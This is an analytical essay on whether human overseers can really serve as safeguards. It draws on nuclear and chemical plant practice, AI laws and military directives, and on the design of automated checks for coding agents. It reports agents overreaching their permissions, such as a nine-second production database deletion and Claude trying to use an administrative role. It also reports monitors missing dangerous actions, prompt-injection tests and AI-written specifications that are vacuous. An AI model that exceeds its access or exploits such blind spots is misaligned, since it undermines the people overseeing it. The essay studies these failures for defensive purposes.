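Before a nuclear or chemical plant can count an operator as a safeguard, its engineers have to show that the operator would have time to act. Engineers call this claiming credit for a human action, and it lets the plant use less automatic protection than it would otherwise need. AI laws also rely on people as safeguards, but they require much less evidence that those people can do the job.

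### Thirty minutes in a nuclear plant

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates Britain's nuclear sites, expects a plant to get through roughly the first 30 minutes of a fault without help from its operators. According to ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for its inspectors, safety systems should start automatically if a fault needs a response within that time. They must also have enough capacity to work unaided. For example, a tank of emergency cooling water should hold enough to last until operators can arrange more.

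The clock starts when the plant alerts its operators that a safety system has to act. The association of Western European nuclear regulators starts it at the fault itself, so if the alarm takes five minutes to sound, operators have only 25 minutes left. After the alert, the earliest time at which a British designer can assume that operators have finished a task is:

the longer of 30 minutes and the time for diagnosis and planning + the time to carry out the task

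Suppose operators need 12 minutes to diagnose a fault and plan a response, then eight minutes to start a backup pump. They would probably finish in 20 minutes, but the designer must count diagnosis and planning as 30 minutes, for a total of 38. If the pump has to start within 35 minutes, the designer can't rely on the operators and has to automate the pump or find another way to gain time. If diagnosis and planning take 40 minutes, the designer must count all 40, for a total of 48.

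ONR describes the 30 minutes as a design principle, and the figure did not come from measuring operators. It is based on the premise that people are most likely to make mistakes just after a fault begins, when they are under stress and facing many alarms. At Three Mile Island in 1979, for instance, operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling within minutes. ONR wants designs to prevent operators from disabling a safety system that is working correctly, while still letting them start one early or step in if it fails.

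As an exception, an existing plant can claim a faster human response if its owner shows that automation is not reasonably practicable and that the operators have time to spare. The alarm must be unmistakable, the action must be simple, and operators must practise it regularly. Some individual jobs also qualify. ONR's example is a crane driver, who is already controlling the load, faces only a few possible faults and can respond to all of them by stopping the crane. Someone supervising a coding agent also has a stop button, but seldom gets such a clear signal to press it.

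The rule does not cover severe accidents, which go beyond what the plant was designed to withstand. Engineers can use their best estimate of how quickly operators will respond to these accidents, but ONR tells inspectors to treat with considerable caution any claim that operators will act early, because operators will have faced such accidents only in exercises.

### Counting the minutes

American nuclear plants have a more detailed method, set out in ANSI's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994), usually known as ANS-58.8. The standard sets the times that designers of common types of reactor must allow before they can count on an operator's action. According to an industry white paper that US Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff commented on in NRC (2008), engineers add the time until the first sign of the fault, the time for diagnosis, and at least one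 minute for each manipulation, such as opening a valve. The total has to be shorter than the time available.

Some plants have approval to rely on operators to act in well under 30 minutes. The white paper lists several faults for which operators have less than 15 minutes, including one in which they must switch off the reactor's coolant pumps by hand.

The industry wanted to use shorter times for accidents in which a computer failure also disables the normal automatic protection. It argued that diagnosis need not take longer than a single manipulation if at least two alarms indicated which procedure operators should follow. The regulator's staff replied that treating diagnosis as instantaneous did not seem realistic, because such an accident would set off a cascade of alarms. They also asked for real-time simulations.

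The staff were right to want a test, because an estimate on paper can depend on how engineers count the operator's actions. The industry's proposal allowed one minute for opening two valves and starting a pump if the controls were on the same screen, and three minutes if the operator had to move between screens. Allowing more time for a badly arranged control room is reasonable, but only a trial with real operators can show whether either figure is right.

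### When an alarm counts as protection

Chemical plants and refineries use several independent protection layers, so that an accident happens only if they all fail. An alarm and the operator who responds to it can count as one layer. Engineers first work out the process safety time, which is how long the plant takes to become dangerous after the alarm if nobody does anything. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, estimate it as:

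(dangerous value − alarm value) / rate of change

Akintoye and Harrow applied this to a column that separates xylene from other petrochemicals. A compressor there normally discharges gas at 62°C, the alarm sounds at 80°C, and the design limit is 120°C. An industry guideline recommends allowing an operator at least 20 to 30 minutes to respond to a safety alarm, so the temperature would have to rise by no more than 2°C a minute. When they simulated a loss of cooling, it rose much faster than that, so the alarm did not qualify. Alarms for high pressure and low liquid level in the same column did not qualify either.

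Lowering the alarm temperature would not have helped much, so the column needs an automatic shutdown. At a steady rate of heating, an alarm at 70°C would give the operator only a quarter more time. False alarms would also be more likely, because 70°C is only eight degrees above the normal temperature.

A high-temperature alarm on a generator at another plant did qualify. It is one of 12 alarms that Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) describe in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, where IPL stands for independent protection layer. Operators had ten minutes to respond. In six drills, they took an average of 2.3 minutes and succeeded every time. Bridges and colleagues, who are safety consultants, usually allow the operator no more than half of the process safety time, which is the time before the process becomes dangerous. If the plant followed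 this rule, the generator's process safety time was at least 20 minutes, which would just meet the guideline that the xylene alarms failed.

Six successful drills are weak evidence of reliability on their own, because operators who failed 30% of the time would still pass six in a row about 12% of the time. But across the three companies that provided data, operators passed all 98 drills for the 12 alarms, which is good evidence of a failure rate below 10% if the alarms and operators are similar enough to combine. The drills did not test whether operators would notice an alarm, because a supervisor handed them a card describing it.

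Even if an alarm passes every drill, engineers assume that the operator will fail at least one time in ten, so the alarm and operator together reduce the risk by a factor of ten at most. If overheating would otherwise cause a fire every ten years, they cut this to once in 100 years. A company that tolerates only one such fire in 10,000 years would need other safeguards to reduce the risk by a further factor of 100. In *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive allows a plant to claim more than a factor of ten for an alarm, but only if the alarm meets the stricter standard for safety instrumented systems, the category that includes automatic shutdowns.

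Bridges and colleagues rule out credit in two situations that are common in software. An operator whose mistake caused the fault gets no credit for correcting it, because the cause of the mistake, such as fatigue or lack of knowledge, may still be present. By this rule, a developer who gave an agent bad instructions should not be the only person reviewing the result. Operators also get no credit for diagnosing a novel fault, however much time they have. More time generally helps with diagnosis, and Bridges and colleagues cite estimates that nuclear operators have a 90% chance of a correct diagnosis with ten minutes and 99% with 40. But a plant can't train people for a fault nobody has foreseen, or measure how well they would handle it.

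Aviation guidance was less demanding, since it let Boeing assume an immediate response from 737 MAX pilots without testing it realistically.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies its oversight rules to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help select job applicants or judge whether someone can repay a loan. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them during use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

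The EU AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias, but Article 14 requires only that overseers be able to "remain aware" of it, which is a weak remedy. In a European Commission experiment, professionals followed a biased system as readily as a fair one, despite a warning. The Act would do more if it required providers to measure how often overseers accept wrong outputs.

Overseers must also be able to interrupt the system with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. The safe state matters because stopping a machine halfway through a task can be dangerous. However, Article 14 does not specify how quickly the system must stop, or how much time the overseer should have to notice a fault and press the button. A button that nobody could press in time would hardly allow effective oversight, but the Act provides no test of effectiveness.

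The EU AI Act's most specific rule on human oversight concerns remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a list of wanted people. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities. A second check can catch a careless mistake, but two people looking at the same blurred photograph may well make the same error.

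None of these duties applies yet. Most were due to begin in August 2026, but The National Law Review reported in July that an amendment had postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Commission had proposed a delay partly because the technical standards that would help companies comply were late. Those standards could still explain how to test human oversight, so Article 14 may prove more demanding than its wording suggests. Most coding agents will be unaffected, because the Act classifies systems mainly by their use, and ordinary programming is not on the high-risk list.

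### Directive 3000.09 and "appropriate" human judgment

The AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. Directive 3000.09 has been the United States' policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. The current debate concerns the January 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

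The directive permits autonomous weapons, which it defines as those that can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator, so it does not require a human in the loop. Yet NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a department official who said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". This may describe how the military has used its weapons so far.

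US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 comes close to requiring that operators be able to respond before harm occurs. It defines an "operator-supervised" weapon as one that lets operators intervene and end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". But it sets no minimum time for intervening, and it is more lenient with some of the fastest weapons. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks" are exempt, as long as they target equipment and not people.

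The waiver makes sense because a ship under attack from dozens of missiles can't wait for a person to consider each one. But supervision is also least likely to work in these conditions, as the loss of the British Tornado showed. Weapons that skip the senior review must still go through realistic testing. The directive also requires advance limits on the time and area of an attack, and a weapon that cannot stay within them must stop or prompt for more input. These requirements may protect bystanders better than an operator with a few seconds to object.

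In 2026, both the White House and Congress moved to change the policy. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year, so the 2023 wording may no longer be current. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that there is no agreed international definition of lethal autonomous weapons, and Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the American definitions also need updating.

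Later in June, a Senate committee approved a draft law that would turn "appropriate levels of human judgment" from a policy into a legal requirement. Weapons would need a way for operators to intervene, a fail-safe that gives them manual control, and enough monitoring data for them to use it. The military would have to keep records of how each system selects targets and a database of failures and near misses. A related bill from the Office of Senator Coons (2026) would require operators to keep a means of deactivating systems that behave in unintended or illegal ways. These measures would give operators better tools than the directive guarantees, and the database could help show how often people use them successfully. But the Arms Control Association's summary of the draft mentions no minimum response time, and NOTUS reports that the bill does not detail what human judgment would look like.

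### Twenty seconds for each target

The directive may not cover software that only recommends targets, because it applies only to weapons. CSIS, a Washington think tank, favours treating the whole process from finding a target to attacking it as a weapon system.

Testimony from Israeli intelligence officers suggests how little human approval can involve in this kind of system. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call published interviews with six officers about Lavender, an AI system that they said identified suspected militants in Gaza as bombing targets. One officer said they spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it and added no value as a human beyond a stamp of approval. According to the magazine, officers mainly checked that the target was a man, even though the army knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases.

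The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It said its information systems are tools for analysts, who must independently check that each target meets the requirements of international law and the military's own rules. The officers were anonymous, so outsiders cannot easily establish how widespread the practice was. Both accounts could be partly true, because officers under pressure may skip an independent check that the rules require.

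If the officers' account is accurate, the pressure that prevented proper oversight came from the number of targets and from superiors who accepted such a brief check, not from the system's speed. No attack could go ahead until someone approved it, so an officer could in principle have taken an hour. The check was also poorly suited to catching the likely error, since confirming that a target is male doesn't show whether the system has wrongly identified him as a militant. Under a rule that required only that a person approve each attack, this would count as human control.

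### Ben Green's review of 41 policies

Ben Green's 2022 paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* reviewed 41 such policies from around the world. Some restricted decisions made entirely by machine. Others required that officials be free to override an algorithm, or that human involvement be "meaningful".

Green argued that people cannot reliably do what these policies require of them, and that the policies can therefore legitimise flawed systems by promising protection that people can't provide. An agency that could never defend letting an unreliable algorithm make decisions may feel able to use it if an official makes the final decision, and can then blame the official when something goes wrong. For example, in 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial program's prediction of whether a defendant would reoffend, despite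 doubts about the program's accuracy and fairness. The court relied on warnings and the judges' own discretion to prevent misuse.

Green would require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that people can oversee it in the proposed way. The public or its representatives could then reject it.

The first part of the argument is somewhat too broad, since experiments have found that people who are better than an AI at a task can improve its results. But that finding strengthens the case for asking agencies for evidence, because nobody can tell in advance whether a given overseer is one of those people. The claim about legitimacy is harder to prove, because a review of policies can show what they require but not whether agencies would have rejected the same systems without an oversight rule.

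### The case for broad legal duties

Defenders of broad legal duties have good reasons to oppose writing one response time into the AI Act. No single number would suit every use of AI. Thirty minutes is far too long for a car's emergency brakes and might be too short for a decision to take away someone's benefits. Technology also changes quickly. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 directive, told NOTUS that it was written to adapt to new technologies, and Senator Mike Rounds warned that a policy on military AI could be out of date in six months. But these reasons are weaker support for requiring no evidence about time, because ONR sets a default figure and allows exceptions for those who can justify them.

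Another argument is that a legal duty makes somebody accountable. If a bank has to appoint an overseer and give them authority, it can't simply blame its software for an unfair refusal. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, warns that the blame may instead fall on the overseer, who becomes a "liability sponge" for faults in the system's design. After the Uber crash, for example, the company settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide. Htin also argues more broadly that laws such as the AI Act require oversight without ensuring that people are able to provide it. This is a little unfair to the Act, which does require competent overseers and places its main duties on companies, but it doesn't require those companies to show that their overseers succeed.

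The strongest argument for human involvement may be that it lets people challenge a decision after it is made, rather than that it catches faults as they happen. The EU's data protection law gives people some rights over important decisions made entirely by machine, including the right to have a person intervene and to contest the result. A rejected applicant may know something that neither the algorithm nor the first reviewer did, such as that a debt on their record belongs to somebody else. They are also entitled to an explanation and a hearing, whether or not these change the outcome. An appeal leaves time to investigate, so it does not depend on how quickly anyone reacts. But it helps only if someone can still correct the decision, so it cannot help a person killed by mistake.

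Courts can also give broad wording some force. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A company therefore cannot always avoid the law by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends.

### What a time-and-evidence test would add

A law could keep these broad duties and still require evidence whenever a company relies on a person to prevent harm in real time. The company would have to estimate how quickly harm could occur and measure how long its overseers take to respond, including the slowest ones. It would also have to plant realistic faults to test how many the overseers catch. As with alarms, the results would determine how much credit the company could claim for its overseers.

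Such a test would make human and automatic safeguards easier to compare. Going by the figures from Anthropic's experiment, human approval reduced the danger from harmful commands by a factor of only about 1.2, while the automated check reduced it by a factor of about nine. The second figure is close to the most that a plant can normally claim for an alarm and its operator, but neither safeguard would be enough by itself to protect something irreplaceable.

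The results would also help courts decide whether a company had been negligent. Htin relies on a well-known American formula under which a company is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 million loss, so the expected loss is $100,000 a year. If an overseer who costs $50,000 a year would stop 90% of such losses, the benefit is $90,000, and the formula requires the company to hire one. If the overseer would stop only 14%, the benefit is $14,000, and the money would be better spent on something else. A court needs a measured detection rate to know which case applies.

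There are good objections to making such tests compulsory. The tests work best where people agree on what counts as an error, and they agree far more about a deleted database than about a choice between two job applicants. Small organisations may not be able to afford them. A company could plant faults that are easy to spot, or test its overseers when they are fresh and expecting trouble, so somebody independent would have to check the design. A good score on known faults would also be weak evidence that overseers could catch a new kind.

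A company might also respond to a poor result by removing the overseer and keeping the system. The law would therefore have to specify what must happen after such a result. ONR's guidance already does this for nuclear plants. An owner who cannot support a claim about what operators will do should change the plant or how it runs until it no longer depends on that claim.

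## What makes oversight workable, and how well the measures perform

A company can rely less on its overseers by limiting or slowing the damage a system can do, or by having software do the checking. It can also help its overseers by giving them fewer decisions to make and better information.

### Limits on speed and damage

Narrow permissions restrict what an agent can do, however fast it acts. If PocketOS's access token had covered only internet domains, the nine-second deletion of its database would have failed with an error. Anthropic describes a similar near miss in which one of its staff asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. An automated check stopped it, but the check would have been unnecessary if Claude's own credentials had not let it grant that role.

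Manheim and Homewood give older examples of fixed limits. Medical infusion pumps have set ranges for dose and flow rate, industrial robots work inside safety cages, and aircraft guidance systems may operate only within specified speeds, altitudes and weather conditions. People also monitor all of these continuously, but the limits still hold when those people make mistakes or tire of alarms. Such limits are harder to write for a coding agent because the access it needs changes from task to task.

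A sandbox restricts everything at once, but it takes work to maintain. According to Anthropic, someone has to configure each new capability, and the isolation breaks whenever the agent needs the network or the host computer. The agents in the UK AI Security Institute's test could reach a real software project because the institute had given them internet access. Developers may switch off a sandbox that keeps interrupting their work, so a less restrictive one that they leave on may protect them better.

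Making actions reversible lengthens the time to harm. If a database keeps deleted records for 30 days before erasing them, even someone who reads only a weekly report has time to undo a mistaken deletion. Claude Code lets the agent edit files inside a project without any check because version control keeps the old versions. This protection disappears if one action can destroy both the original and the copy, as happened at PocketOS, so backups need to be somewhere the agent cannot reach.

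A staged release limits how many people a fault affects. Suppose a service handles 1,000 requests a second, and a faulty change makes 5% of them fail. If the company installs the change on every server and takes ten minutes to notice, 30,000 requests fail. If it starts with 1% of the servers, only 300 fail in the same ten minutes. Software can compare the error rate on those servers with the rate on the rest and automatically restore the old version (a rollback).

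In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' computers without releasing it in stages. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows machines were affected. Withdrawing the update did not repair machines that could no longer start, and staff had to fix many of them by hand. CrowdStrike has since released such updates in stages.

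A small first stage often misses rare faults. The servers in the example receive ten requests a second, so a fault that affects one request in a million would take about three and a half days to have a 95% chance of appearing. The three layers of retries would look normal at every stage as long as the database stayed healthy. Rollback also has limits, because it restores the program but doesn't undo effects such as duplicate charges to customers.

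Trading halts give people time by stopping a whole market. The pause in the flash crash lasted five seconds, but under current American rules, share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close before 3.25 p.m., and again if it falls 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Fifteen minutes is long enough for people to read the news and reconsider their orders, but the halt doesn't address the cause of the fall.

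A halt can also speed up the fall it is supposed to interrupt, because traders may rush to sell before it starts. China introduced market-wide halts on 4 January 2016, with thresholds of 5% and 7%. They closed the market early on two of the first four trading days, and regulators then suspended them, acknowledging that some investors had sold sooner as a threshold approached. A similar rule for AI agents could pause any agent that deletes more than 100 records in a minute. The company might still lose 100 records, but the overseer could then take as long as needed to decide about the rest.

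### An automated check on each command

Fixed limits cannot settle every case. Deleting an old code branch may be what the user wanted or a serious mistake, depending on what they asked for. The automated check in Claude Code is designed to make this judgement at machine speed.

Claude Code lets the agent take most actions without review. The agent can read and search files, which changes nothing, and edit files in the project. For everything else, including shell commands and web requests, a language model decides whether to allow the action before it runs. The model first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it blocks the action, it reconsiders, this time reasoning in writing before it decides.

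The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier actions. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that the agent cannot argue its way to approval. It leaves out the results because they may contain instructions planted by an attacker, and a separate program scans the results for such instructions. But these omissions leave the checking model with less information. If the agent tries to cancel a job with a particular number, for example, the checking model cannot tell whether the agent found the number in a real search or made it up.

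When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to decide. If nobody is there to ask, the program stops.

In March 2026, Anthropic reported these error rates:

| Test | First step alone | Both steps |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 actions from real use) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
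| Overreaching actions missed (52 from real use) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempted data leaks missed (1,000 artificial cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overreaching action is one that goes beyond what the user authorised. The second step cuts false alarms from about 850 to 40 in every 10,000 harmless actions, but it lets more dangerous actions through. A human overseer faces the same trade-off. Anthropic designed the check mainly for people who would otherwise turn off permission prompts, and they would be unlikely to tolerate the higher rate of false alarms.

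In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request) without intending it to overwrite the project's history.

The 17% figure is uncertain because it represents only about nine of the 52 actions. If the 52 were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. But Anthropic collected them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample is not random and leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

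Apollo Research, an outside tester, has since tested the check by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used the results to strengthen the check, and the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Among the attacks that Anthropic never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The improvement therefore seems to extend beyond the examples Anthropic had studied.

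Another test, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, used web pages and other material containing hidden instructions. With the check on, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models. But only 0.09% succeeded without it, so the check had almost nothing to prevent. Attacks on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% with its own automatic review, which is better evidence that automated checks help.

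### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic compared the automated check with manual approval in everyday use by studying sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. All came from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check.

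These percentages do not show how often harm occurs overall, because they cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manually approved sessions and 3% of automatically checked ones, for example, serious harm would have occurred in 63 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 72 of every 100,000 automatic ones, which would reverse the result. If the systems instead flagged a larger share of the manual sessions, the check's true advantage would be larger than it appears.

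Users also chose which mode to work in, and those who approved actions by hand may have been working on riskier projects. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells the product and reports that business customers who use the check submit about 25% more pull requests. The result agrees with the experiment on 1,053 testers, but it is too weak to show how much safer the check is. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems.

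### What a proof guarantees

The check on commands determines whether an action is acceptable, but it doesn't show whether the agent's code is correct. Developers usually check correctness with tests, which cover only the cases somebody tries. An input of just 100 bytes can take more than 10²⁴⁰ different values, too many to try. Formal verification instead proves mathematically that a program has a certain property for every input.

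Until recently, proving code correct was too difficult for most software. *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* tracked successive models up to April 2026 on the same 20 tasks. The share of tasks on which they passed the tests was 75 to 95 percentage points higher than the share on which they proved their code correct.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported proofs for 123 open-source software libraries, produced with a partner called Theorem. The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs to see whether any make it crash. The researchers restated the expected outcome of each test as a mathematical property of the compiled program. Claude then wrote a proof of that property, and the core of Rocq, a proof-checking program, verified it. Claude also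 found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years and fixed some of them.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs guarantee that when a program built from one of the libraries starts at one of 239 entry points and receives any input under 64 MB, it will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The guarantee assumes a program that does one thing at a time on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and Linux behaving as the researchers modelled it.

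The guarantee does not cover other entry points, other kinds of processor or, in general, whether the output is correct. An image library that turned every photograph upside down could still have the property. Proving it is much easier than proving full correctness, which may partly explain why the project succeeded so soon after models had struggled with the 20 tasks.

*Beyond Type-checking* (2026) explains that a proof shows code is correct only relative to certain assumptions and to its specification, the formal statement of what the code should do. A proof checker compares the code with the specification, so it cannot detect that the specification is wrong.

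*Spec-Harness* (2026) describes a function that was supposed to swap uppercase and lowercase letters and leave other characters alone. A language model wrote a specification that required only that a lowercase letter become some capital letter, so a function that turned every lowercase letter into Q would have met it. The verification tool accepted this specification, and it also accepted one that required nothing at all.

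Weak specifications can be very common. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) examined an automated system in which a language model wrote both the code and its proofs. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the results, but only 1.9% had a proof that connected the code to a separately defined statement of what it should do. In the kind of case the paper analyses, the verifier had proved, for example, that the program would finish, but had assumed that it gave the expected answers.

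Even a strong theorem may allow more than a reader expects. In *who watches the watchers*, the blogger kirancodes quotes a theorem about a compression library, which says that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. A program that never changed the data would also satisfy it, though it would compress nothing. The theorem also does not cover damaged files, because the compressor never produced them.

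People therefore still have to decide what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that this has become the bottleneck now that AI can write the proofs. They work for a company that sells verification, but Wayne (2026), who teaches formal methods, makes a similar point in *What TLA+ can and can't check*. Nobody can verify a property without first stating it, and some properties are impossible to express in a given formal language.

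Formal verification can still make the overseer's job much easier. A person can study ten lines of specification without hurrying, instead of reading thousands of lines of code. They can also test the specification on examples, such as checking whether it would allow "b" to become "Q". *AfterVibe* (2026) cites research in which running specifications on examples caught errors that a language model judge had missed.

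### Who oversees the checker?

Somebody has to oversee an automated checker, so automated checks could simply move the problem. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, convincingly explains why proofs largely avoid this. People have verified the proof checker, a small program that rejects invalid proofs, so it does not matter if the model that writes the proofs sometimes produces nonsense. People then have to examine only the specification and its assumptions.

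The model that checks commands is far too complicated to verify in this way, but nobody has to oversee it in real time. Researchers can spend weeks testing it on prepared attacks and repeat the tests for each new version, whereas a developer who has to approve a command may have only a few seconds. Moving human oversight from the commands to the model is therefore worthwhile if it replaces an urgent task with one that people can do carefully.

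The disadvantage is that a flaw in a widely used check affects all its users at once. A tired developer who approves a dangerous command usually harms only one project, but an update that makes the check worse at recognising such commands reduces protection for thousands of projects on the same day.

The checker and the agent may also make the same mistake. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested whether language models could write correct specifications for programs that contained errors. The models produced a valid specification that matched the requirements for only about a quarter of these programs. Most of the other specifications did not let the faulty code pass. Those that did usually passed it because the model had relied on the code and described what the program did instead of what it should have done.

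Shared mistakes greatly reduce the value of a second check. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% get past both. If half of each check's misses come from a shared misunderstanding, more than 5% get past both. Anthropic's coding agent and the check on it may share misunderstandings, because both are language models from the same company. Hiding the agent's explanations from the check prevents the agent from persuading it, but both could still misread a request in the same way.

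Safeguards that work in different ways are less likely to fail together. A restricted access token and a backup the agent cannot reach do not depend on any model's judgement, so they still protect the data if the agent and the model checking it both misinterpret what the user wanted.

### Better decisions for the overseer

In their August 2026 paper, Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers should give the overseer's mental needs as much weight as the agent's abilities. They warn of a vicious circle in which tired people tend to approve whatever sounds fluent and confident, agents trained on those approvals learn to produce more fluent and confident output, and careful oversight becomes even harder. They have not observed this, but the prediction follows from how developers commonly use human feedback.

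One of the main proposals is to ask people for fewer, more important decisions. The agent would work freely within set limits, finish a logical unit of work and then present all the changes together, after software had checked anything that did not require judgement. At five seconds each, 100 approval prompts take a little over eight minutes, enough time for two four-minute decisions. This helps only if those two decisions include the dangerous ones, which depends on how well the limits and automated checks work.

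A plan is one kind of larger decision, and users already reject plans far more often than single commands. Software could hold the agent to an approved plan by asking the user before the agent changes any file the plan doesn't list.

Mitchell and colleagues also want to slow overseers down at important moments. An overseer might have to record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as "What assumption does your approval rest on?" Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge evidence that users may dislike systems that discourage overreliance. Companies selling agents therefore have a reason to leave these steps out.

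Slowing a system down helps only if the overseer has useful information to examine. If the agent writes the summary that the overseer reads, the same mistake can appear in both the agent's action and its summary. Before someone approves a deletion, the prompt could show the number of affected records and the date of the latest backup, taken directly from the database. Anthropic has made a similar change to its automated check, which now receives the project's current state before a command that could discard unsaved work.

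Companies can also test whether overseers are still paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors and giving anyone who misses one a break, a different task or more training. Managers could watch for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure without reviewing any better. For example, an overseer who knows that managers time each review might wait before clicking.

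Rotation deals with fatigue but not with fading skills, so Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying work without AI. A programmer, for example, might fix some bugs by hand each week, though this would use up some of the time that the agent saves. The World Economic Forum's opinion article *The oversight paradox* makes the same recommendation and compares it to pilots flying without autopilot. It also argues that rules should require overseers to demonstrate that they can override the system.

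People may oversee a system badly if their job is mainly to check everything. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which small groups of psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases or on the kinds of mistake the system tended to make. They also wanted a clear role, insight into how the system reached its decisions, a meaningful contribution and contact with other overseers.

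The evidence for these measures is weaker than the evidence for automated checks. Faas and colleagues studied what overseers wanted, not whether it helped them find more errors. Mitchell and colleagues took many of their ideas from research on other kinds of automation and added some of their own, but did not test the package on people who oversee agents. A company that adopts it should measure the results, perhaps with the same planted errors.

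Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents improve. Some people expect overseers to adapt by themselves, as they learned to judge search results, but Mitchell and colleagues reply that search engine users assess pages, whereas an agent's users have to authorise its actions while keeping track of a complicated plan. Their concern is reasonable, although the studies in which people received feedback suggest that overseers might learn more than short experiments show.

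### Systems that developers should not build

Mitchell and Ghosh took a stronger position in an earlier paper with Luccioni and Pistilli, *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They argued that risks to people grow as users give up more control and that developers should not build agents that operate without any human constraints. Bainbridge had earlier made much the same argument about some industrial plants.

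This argument allows some unsupervised agents. An agent that runs overnight in a sandbox, with a spending limit and no access to live data, still works within limits that people set. The argument is strongest for a general-purpose agent with wide permissions, because nobody can list everything it might do and write limits to match.

The main objection to a ban is that it would also give up the systems' benefits, and that less careful developers might build them anyway. Whether the benefits justify the risk depends on the use. Manheim and Homewood think that some applications, such as a text adventure game, may need little or no oversight. They also mention research on "safeguarded AI", which would use mathematical models of the world to prove that a system stays within safe limits. If that research succeeds, some systems that are now too dangerous could become acceptable, but the proofs would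 hold in practice only if the models described the world accurately enough.

### Safeguards for a coding agent in production

Manheim and Homewood propose a form with seven fields for documenting each safeguard. The table below fills it in for an invented coding agent that fixes bugs in an online shop's ordering service and can change the live system:

| Field | Staged release | Human approval |
|---|---|---|
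| Method | Each change runs on 1% of servers for an hour, and software restores the old version if errors rise | An engineer approves any deletion of records or change to the database's structure |
| Timing and type | Set in advance; technical control | During operation; human control |
| Risks addressed | Crashes and failed orders | Permanent loss of customers' records |
| Human involvement | An engineer investigates after a rollback | The engineer waits to approve until they have seen the number of affected records and a recent backup |
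| Conditions for it to work | Faults appear within an hour, and the old version can still read the data | There are at most five requests a day, and the agent cannot reach the database by another route |
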